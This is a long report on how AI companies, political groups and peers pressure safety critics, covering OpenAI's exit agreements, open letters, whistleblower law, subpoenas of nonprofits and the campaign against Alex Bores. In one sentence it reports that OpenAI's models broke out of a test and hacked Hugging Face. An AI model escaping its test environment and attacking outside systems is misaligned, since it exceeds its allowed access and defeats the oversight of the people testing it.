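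Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, rejects the charge that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many of them are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Public First's donor list gives some reason for that worry. An advocacy group that gets half its money from Anthropic can easily support testing rules that Anthropic also supports, but campaigning for Anthropic to stop would risk its largest known source of income.

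## Case reports from AI companies: contracts, resignations and open letters

Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks many safety advocates are too close to AI companies, risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI when he left in April 2024. The company routinely asked departing staff to sign a promise never to speak badly of it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused.

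### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as "units", a form of equity that vests over time, meaning that employees earn it by working for a set period. OpenAI's documents allowed the company to take back vested units in four steps, although people in the technology industry usually assume that a company can't take back vested equity.

1. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity in April 2023. They provided that a leaver's vested units would disappear unless the leaver signed a general release (a promise not to bring legal claims) within 60 days.
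2. When someone left, OpenAI sent a release that also contained a non-disparagement agreement. According to the Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes, it banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and a signer broke it merely by admitting that it existed.
3. In at least two cases the papers gave the leaver seven days to sign. One person asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative repeated the deadline. Another was told by email that refusing to sign could affect their equity.
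4. One leaver declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then wrote that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales.

The ban on sales mattered because OpenAI was a private company, and staff could normally sell their units only at occasional events that it arranged. Someone excluded from these events would still own units worth millions on paper but might wait years to get any money for them. OpenAI could therefore pressure departing staff and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested units.

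Leavers made a lifelong promise and got in return only equity they had already earned. Contract law generally requires each side to give something new, so a court might have refused to enforce the agreement. But a leaver with a week to decide would have had to risk their savings on a court doing so.

### What Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried, while TIME reported about $2 million. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. At the lower valuation, losing it would have left the family with at most about $300,000 (1.7 × 15/85 = 0.3 million).

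He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he wasn't entirely free to speak. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say, that media attention scared him a bit, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. These statements make it hard to explain his refusal as a plan to profit from publicity.

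One of his peers, Simeon_c, suggested that AI safety funders repay him part of what he had lost by refusing, so that others would refuse too. Another participant argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify someone from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy. If many employers in the field agreed, departing employees who hoped to work in AI safety would have a career reason to refuse as well as a financial reason to sign. The financial reason would usually be much bigger, since someone earning $150,000 a year would need more than 11 years to earn $1.7 million.

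### What OpenAI changed

Vox described the agreement on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May, Vox published company documents signed by Altman and Kwon. Gizmodo took them to suggest that Altman did know about the terms. His signature proves that he approved them but not that he knew what they said, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. Kwon's signature is harder to explain as an oversight because it was on a letter stating plainly that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units.

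The next day OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. So Kokotajlo apparently kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees, so some may have remained bound. OpenAI was vaguer about share sales, saying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change.

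By then most departing employees had signed under the pressure. William Saunders, a research engineer who worked on controlling very powerful AI, is an example of what they may have held back. He resigned in February 2024 and, when asked why, said "no comment". In June, after the release, he told the New York Times that he hadn't joined OpenAI to put things out into the world and fix them afterwards. He probably already held that opinion when he left, so self-censorship explains his earlier silence better than a change of mind does. The release may not have been the only reason he spoke out, because two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers had left in May and their exits encouraged others to speak.

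### Similar terms at other companies

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it, too, had included non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. In the safety policy it adopted that October, it promised not to use such clauses in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. No document appears to have emerged showing that any frontier AI company other than OpenAI tied vested shares to silence.

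In 2025, Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who had published a critical memoir. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. Her book was not about AI catastrophe, but the case shows AI researchers that Meta may enforce a similar agreement eight years after they sign it.

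### People who left and spoke about risk

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and called the race towards human-level AI a risky gamble (Nolan, 2025). The year before, an OpenAI spokesperson had responded to former staff in general terms, saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked the court for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Several of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, also signed a public letter on the same subject, according to Fortune. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. A year earlier, a former employee could have lost all their equity for a single critical sentence, so the release from that restriction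 probably made it easier to oppose the company publicly.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma didn't accuse the company of any specific failure, and readers can't tell whether he was discreet or had nothing specific to report. He said he hoped to study poetry, which meant leaving a very well-paid career, at least for a while.

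Dismissals are harder to interpret, because the two sides usually disagree about the reason. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, citing a leak of information. Aschenbrenner says the material contained nothing secret and that the trouble started when he shared a memo about poor security with the board. He then founded an investment fund that bets on AI, and he has probably earned more from it than he did at OpenAI.

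Speaking out doesn't seem to have ended the other well-known critics' careers either. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the website of its scenario *AI 2027* within weeks. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and now works at Anthropic. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed a 2024 open letter criticising AI companies, also work there. Anthropic's shares have risen so much since then that the move may have made them richer than staying at OpenAI would have.

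Most critics could probably expect worse outcomes than these, since staff who are easier to replace would have fewer job offers. The complaints were also mostly about OpenAI, which helped because a rival has little reason to resent criticism of a competitor. Someone who thinks every frontier company should stop has no such rival to turn to.

### Two open letters

The 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn*, had 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously, and to support a culture of open criticism. The letter listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. Six of the signers withheld their names, and Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI employees among them feared retaliation.

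The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,134 signers at the first count. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

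A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 267 anonymous signers, or 24%. The table breaks them down by employer. Its last column comes from Andrew Trask, who divided a slightly later count of signers by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Share of staff who signed |
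|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no figure |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | no figure |
| **Total** | **1,134** | **267** | **24%** | |

The anonymous share of signatories fell from 46% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, but it fell further among current employees, from four in five to about one in four. Most of those who gave their names in 2024 had already left their companies. All four current OpenAI employees who signed that year were anonymous, and the only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also signed in 2026.

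### Why less anonymity need not mean less fear

*Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 letter, asked for much less than *A Right to Warn*, which accused companies of silencing their staff and demanded that they change. The 2026 letter asked no company to do anything, and called for a way to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. An employee with valuable shares could sign it without endorsing anything that would hurt their own company more than its competitors.

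Its wording is also milder. It warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" but doesn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. MIRI's Nate Soares called the letter "softpedaling". It opens with the hope that AI could create a dramatically better future, while Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Both accounts imply that the organisers softened the language to win more signatures. An anonymity rate doesn't measure this restraint, because everyone signed the same softened text.

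Some signers restored the stronger language in their own comments. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others were more cautious than the letter. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good. Only 70 of the 1,134 signers had left a public comment by the end of the first day, so these remarks are a poor guide to what the rest believed.

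Company leaders had also made it safe for employees to sign. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies officially endorsed the statement. An OpenAI employee who signed in 2026 was agreeing with their employer, whereas one who signed in 2024 was accusing it. A signature that pleases an employer is weaker evidence that the signer is brave, or that AI is dangerous, than one that might get the signer fired.

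Timing may also have helped, because a worried employee is less likely to look eccentric after a safety incident. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported widespread alarm inside the companies.

Differences between companies only partly fit the idea that anonymity reflects fear of an employer. At Google, 35% of signatories were anonymous, compared with 21% of everyone else, a gap too large to be chance. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic supported the letter, while Google made only a general statement about developing AI safely. Google staff therefore had less assurance that their employer approved.

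But Anthropic's staff were more likely to sign anonymously than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Meta fits the pattern even less well. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Only 18% of Meta's 62 signers withheld their names, though that is too small a group to show much.

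People may also hide their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as a dislike of publicity or fear of online abuse, and a foreign employee may worry more about a visa than about a manager. The list of names also includes one OpenAI signer under the pseudonym Roon and a few people who gave only one name, so slightly more than 24% withheld a full name.

A high anonymity rate can be a good sign, because it can mean that employees who are afraid to be named trust the organisers enough to sign anonymously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees of a company support a letter. Sixty sign it by name and 40 are afraid to. If 10 of those 40 sign anonymously, the rate is 10/70, or 14%. If 30 do, it is 30/90, or 33%, although the same number of employees are afraid.

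Counting named signers as a share of all staff avoids this problem. About 7.3% of Anthropic's staff signed by name, compared with 2.6% of OpenAI's and 1.2% of Google's. Fear could explain why an Anthropic employee was about six times as likely to sign by name as a Google employee. Selection could also explain it, because people who worry about AI often choose to work at Anthropic, while Google employs many people who have little to do with frontier models.

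### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected people who report illegal acts. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised the signers of the 2024 open letter without charge, pointed out that these laws leave a gap for AI staff, who may see serious dangers that involve no illegal act.

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap. OpenAI subpoenaed some advocates during the bill's passage. Since January 2026, the law has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the matter, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve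 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of report. It would protect contractors as well as employees, whatever their role, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights.

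| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general about a specific catastrophic danger | protected | protected |
| An engineer whose job isn't managing risk reports the same danger | not protected | protected |
| A contractor reports it | not protected | protected |
| An employee reports a security weakness that could allow theft | only if it meets the tests above | protected |
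| An employee tells a journalist or posts a warning online | not protected | not protected |
| An employee says that leaders can't be trusted, without naming a specific danger | not protected | not protected |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only risk staff. This is a serious limit because engineers who train a model may notice a problem before the safety team does. Those engineers would have to rely on older laws, which mostly apply only when an employee suspects a violation.

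Neither measure would have done much for Kokotajlo. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", which is a judgement about character rather than a report of a specific danger. He also told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this more specific claim, but he made it to a newspaper, and a search engine test in 2022 would hardly have met SB 53's threshold. SB 53 would stop OpenAI from using its old exit agreement to block a report to the attorney general, but would still let a company pay a departing employee to keep criticism out of the press.

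Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another way to raise safety concerns. Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. A researcher who believed that the company had knowingly left a danger out of its share prospectus could report this to the regulator, but would have to frame a concern about human life as a complaint about financial disclosure.

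### People who stayed silent

Before May 2024, the agreement kept public complaints from former OpenAI employees rare and its own existence hidden, so an outsider might have concluded that people left content. Kokotajlo later estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described them as "individually giving up". Only five former OpenAI employees had signed *A Right to Warn* by name.

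Trask's figures imply that about 96% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Some of them must have been afraid to sign, while others disagreed with it, thought it too weak or never heard about it. The list of signatures doesn't show how many people were in each group.

It also can't show how many employees think the warnings are exaggerated. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, employees who doubt them have some reason to keep quiet. The main public statement on the other side that month, a letter defending openly available models, collected signatures from 235 companies, so individual doubters could not sign it.

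Journalists mostly hear from people who have already left, are able to risk a dispute with the company and have something to report. OpenAI could help show how many others there are by disclosing how many former employees had signed the agreement since 2019. It presumably has that number, because it wrote to former employees in 2024 to release them from the agreement.

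## Case reports from advocates and legislators: subpoenas, election attacks and public hostility

OpenAI's exit agreements could silence only former employees, whose shares the company could threaten. Since 2025, some critics who never worked for an AI company have faced other kinds of pressure. OpenAI demanded private documents from at least seven nonprofits, and Leading the Future, the political network that wants light regulation, spent about $8 million to keep a New York legislator out of Congress.

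### How OpenAI came to subpoena its critics

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and sued the company in 2024, saying it had betrayed its founding aims as a nonprofit. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company. In March a federal judge refused to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company but offered Musk an early trial, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims the next month. In August the judge ruled that Musk must answer the claim that he tried to harm OpenAI with public statements and a "sham bid" for its assets, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025).

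The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who had helped Musk. A party to a US lawsuit can send outsiders subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoenas as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

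On 19 August, a man brought legal papers to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names five other recipients: the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

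Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the demands to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprints all nine in *OpenAI #15*. Six mainly concerned Musk or bids for OpenAI. The other three were much broader, asking for the names of all Encode's donors, with dates and amounts, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was then helping to pass. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for documents on two more California bills.

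OpenAI also asked Johnston for all his funding sources and everything he had about its restructuring. He had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a report that drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees, and had organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. If he had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which former employees were talking to him. The demand also gave former employees who heard about it a new reason not to talk to other critics.

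### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said the deputy had phoned ahead to arrange a time. He said the other groups had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that some were suspiciously new. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

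Several facts fit Kwon's explanation poorly, although it is fair to ask who funds an advocacy group, and some groups that want stricter AI rules don't fully answer. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the subpoenaed groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information. Three of the other recipients had filed no brief in the case. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Page thought the common factor was that the groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

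Kwon was partly right about The Midas Project's age. Johnston replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old, so he founded it around March 2024, near the time of Musk's first suit, but the timing is little more than a coincidence. The group took in less than $75,000 the previous year, and Johnston says it has never had money from Musk. He has also said that Musk runs his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looks "saintly in comparison", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

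The journalist Timothy Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. This could explain why the demands were so broad, but not why Kwon kept defending them after critics had pointed out the parts about SB 53. Lee himself said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this.

Some OpenAI staff objected too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He recalled that in 2024 OpenAI had quickly corrected its exit agreements once they became public. His post shows that a senior employee thought open criticism might harm his career, and that he was still able to publish it. Kwon noted that OpenAI had told staff they were free to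 disagree with the company about regulation.

### What the subpoenas cost and achieved

OpenAI seems to have obtained very little. Encode sent a formal objection and handed over nothing (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*), and Johnston avoided producing most of what OpenAI wanted. In late August, a magistrate judge blocked further inquiry into Musk's bid for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). By October, Kwon said that this stage of the case had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

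SB 53 became law, and OpenAI completed its restructuring the following month. Musk had asked a court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The decision didn't settle whether the nonprofits had been right about the restructuring, because it rested on a deadline.

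The subpoenas burdened the nonprofits, though the total cost is hard to calculate. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that recipients would face large legal bills whether they searched their records or fought the demands in court. A $20,000 bill would have been more than a quarter of a year's income for The Midas Project.

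Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance. He says every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Only Johnston has described these refusals, but they are plausible, since an insurer has little to gain from covering a one-man organisation that a company worth $500 billion has already pursued. An uninsured watchdog has to consider whether a lawsuit would close the organisation before it publishes each new report.

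Neither man stopped criticising OpenAI. Calvin did not tell the full story until the governor had signed SB 53, but he says he waited so that a quarrel would not overshadow the bill. Many nonprofit leaders, however, asked a TechCrunch reporter for anonymity that October because they feared retaliation against their groups (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). This is the best evidence that the subpoenas frightened people whom OpenAI had not pursued, but it is limited because these leaders did talk, and nobody knows what others decided not to say.

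The OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, is becoming one of the field's larger funders, so a nonprofit that is thinking of criticising OpenAI may worry about losing a grant as well as receiving a subpoena. The foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the things about the foundation that have unsettled nonprofit leaders. OpenAI's breach with Encode was not permanent, however. Nine months after Calvin went public, OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Encode had helped to organise.

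### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, led the passage of the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people. The super PAC network Leading the Future opposed his original bill but accepted a modified version, according to Newsday (2026). When Bores ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress, the network still made him its main target. Its two leaders said laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI (TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*).

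The early advertisements were cheap compared with later ones. City & State (2026) reported that one in December 2025 cost nearly $120,000 and another in January cost $326,000. In the January ad, the network's Democratic super PAC attacked Bores over his old job at the data company Palantir, saying that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores sent a letter demanding that the super PAC stop making false statements. He said he had left Palantir over its ICE contract, giving up "millions of dollars", according to KEYT. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

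Voters could not have learned from the Palantir ad that its funders objected to Alex Bores's AI law, but politicians could hardly have missed the objection. Adam Billen of Encode, quoted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), said the aim was "to scare other legislators into submission". Encode has a stake in this fight, but Adam Kovacevich, who used to work for Google and now runs a technology trade group, similarly told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians.

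Leading the Future and its opponent Public First, the network for stricter AI rules, had little reason to spend millions on Bores's race except to influence people watching from elsewhere. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said "We win either way," because Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had also backed the RAISE Act. A supporter of AI regulation would take the seat whichever of the two won.

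Groups that want stricter AI rules spent $18–19 million to support Bores. Estimates of Public First's share range from about $12 million, in an article posted by Encode AI, to about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million and said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With Leading the Future's $8 million, spending that worked against Bores totaled about $18 million, nearly the same amount his supporters spent. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reported that the race was the second most expensive House primary on record.

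Lasher won in June 2026 with 39% of the vote. Bores finished about four points behind, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Lasher was the favourite and had the retiring congressman's backing, so the attack ads may have made no difference. After Anthropic's money arrived to help Bores, Leading the Future and several rivals called him a pawn of that company. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

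### Did other legislators take fright?

Before the vote, Bores wrote that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI (Gizmodo, 2026). If true, this is the most direct sign of deterrence. But Bores was asking people to see his race as a test of industry power, which gave him a strong incentive to make the claim as forcefully as he could.

Most other evidence points the other way. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not present the result as a sign that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety. Lasher promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. Calvin argued that the large amount of money supporting Bores had undermined the attempt to intimidate lawmakers.

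State legislators may find that money less reassuring. Bores received much of it because his race was the only one at that point in which both sides had fought hard, and Kovacevich thought another battle like it unlikely. Meta has set up its own super PACs for state-level candidates, according to Future Caucus. An ordinary state legislator's campaign costs far less than a Manhattan primary, so even a few hundred thousand dollars of opposing spending could threaten it, and there may be no billionaire willing to fund a response.

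Most politicians also risk little by staying silent on AI. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, voters ranked AI 29th among 39 issues. A legislator who quietly drops an AI bill will lose few votes and can say that housing took priority. Measuring deterrence would require comparing how many legislators sponsored such bills before and after the campaign, and asking those who stopped for their reasons.

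### Ridicule, threats and their effects

People who speak about catastrophic risk may well be mocked, even though most will never be subpoenaed. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" after Clark published an essay about his fears (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called safety advocates out of touch. TechCrunch devoted part of a podcast that week to why advocating for AI safety had become "uncool" in Silicon Valley.

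Clark could bear this more easily than most because he is a billionaire and nobody at Anthropic was going to dismiss him for worrying about AI. A student choosing a research topic hears the same remarks without that protection. Zeff, who heard Clark give the essay as a speech, thought it sounded genuine.

Ridicule may also change how organisations talk. Fortune reported that when Sacks attacked the "doomer industrial complex", Open Philanthropy responded by stressing AI's "enormous potential" for science and growth before mentioning risk. This was probably sincere, since the foundation had funded scientific research for years, but it was also the kind of answer a mocked organisation would choose. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, attributes part of the hostility to advocates' mistakes and hasty political alliances. If that is right, not all of the hostility is a penalty for warning about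 catastrophe.

The mood in Washington later shifted, though the advocates had little to do with it. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a new frontier model led officials who had dismissed fears about AI to reconsider. People who had spoken early then looked more respectable, although their arguments had not changed.

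Threats have also come from the activists' side. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group says it is committed to non-violence. Such incidents can lead companies to treat peaceful protesters as a security problem, and they give cautious researchers another reason to avoid them. It is unknown how many people have stayed away for that reason or how often advocates receive threats.

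### Famous scientists and junior researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 at the age of 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The same month, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Their main complaint was having to doubt the value of what they had spent decades building, rather than losing money or reputation. A younger researcher with less to regret would feel that doubt less strongly.

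In most other ways fame makes it easier to speak out. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the year after he left Google. The prize was for his research, but it made his warnings much harder to dismiss. Bengio went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, and so had regular access to officials. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with a book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writers who think such fears are overblown have found publishers too.

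Less famous critics have also gained attention. Axios credits Leading the Future's attacks with making Bores nationally prominent. Johnston got interviews, including one on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed, but the interviews would not have replaced the insurance he couldn't buy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a junior researcher who criticises a powerful company has a 5% chance of losing two years' work at $150,000 a year, and a 1% chance of gaining a job or book contract worth an extra $200,000. The expected loss is $15,000 and the expected gain is $2,000. A retired professor with a pension has no job to lose and is much more likely to get the book contract. The junior researcher may still speak, out of conviction or because everyone in their circle already agrees, but they have a financial incentive to stay silent, while the professor's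 financial incentive, if any, is to speak.

The risk of speaking out depends on whom the speaker criticises. A junior researcher who warns about extinction in general terms, while working for a nonprofit that shares the worry, risks little and may impress future employers. Naming a company, campaigning for a law or joining a protest is riskier. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can count on a warmer welcome from Sacks and many investors, but perhaps not from their own colleagues.

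It is hard to tell from the published cases how often any of this happens. Seven nonprofits had revealed subpoenas by October 2025, and others may have received them without saying so. But the Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with Johnston, had not reported receiving one. AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, and few candidates have faced anything like the campaign against Bores. The risk to any one critic may therefore be small. A researcher deciding whether to sign a warning is unlikely to calculate that risk, though, and will more easily remember the deputy who came to Calvin's door.

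## Fieldwork and testimony: pressure from funders and peers

Nearly everyone who works on AI risk will need a grant, a job reference or an invitation from someone else in the field. Many say this dependence makes them careful about what they write. The evidence comes from one academic study, a lot of testimony, often anonymous or partisan, and a few recent cases in which a funder reacted openly to something an applicant had said.

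### How the field decides what counts as good work

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published the academic study in the journal First Monday in 2024. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how it recruits members and develops its claims through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

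The study begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Nobody pays the student to change their mind, but by the time they apply for a grant, they have learned which problems respected people work on and may never have spent much time with anyone who thinks those problems are unimportant.

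Being known already helps researchers get onto the forums. Transformer reports that even professional alignment researchers can join the AI Alignment Forum only after earning "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on its parent site, LessWrong. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger. His reason was efficiency, but a stranger with unfamiliar views still has to do more to get in.

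Forecasting favours people who are willing to give a probability for an event that has never happened. It leaves out people who think nobody can usefully estimate the chance of extinction. This doesn't inherently favour alarm, because the probability can be 1% or 90%.

AI safety researchers often publish their papers on forums or preprint sites, where the first readers tend to share their assumptions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. If checks are that rare, readers have to rely more on an author's reputation in the community.

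Funders' preferences can also influence which subjects researchers choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own work on the subject.

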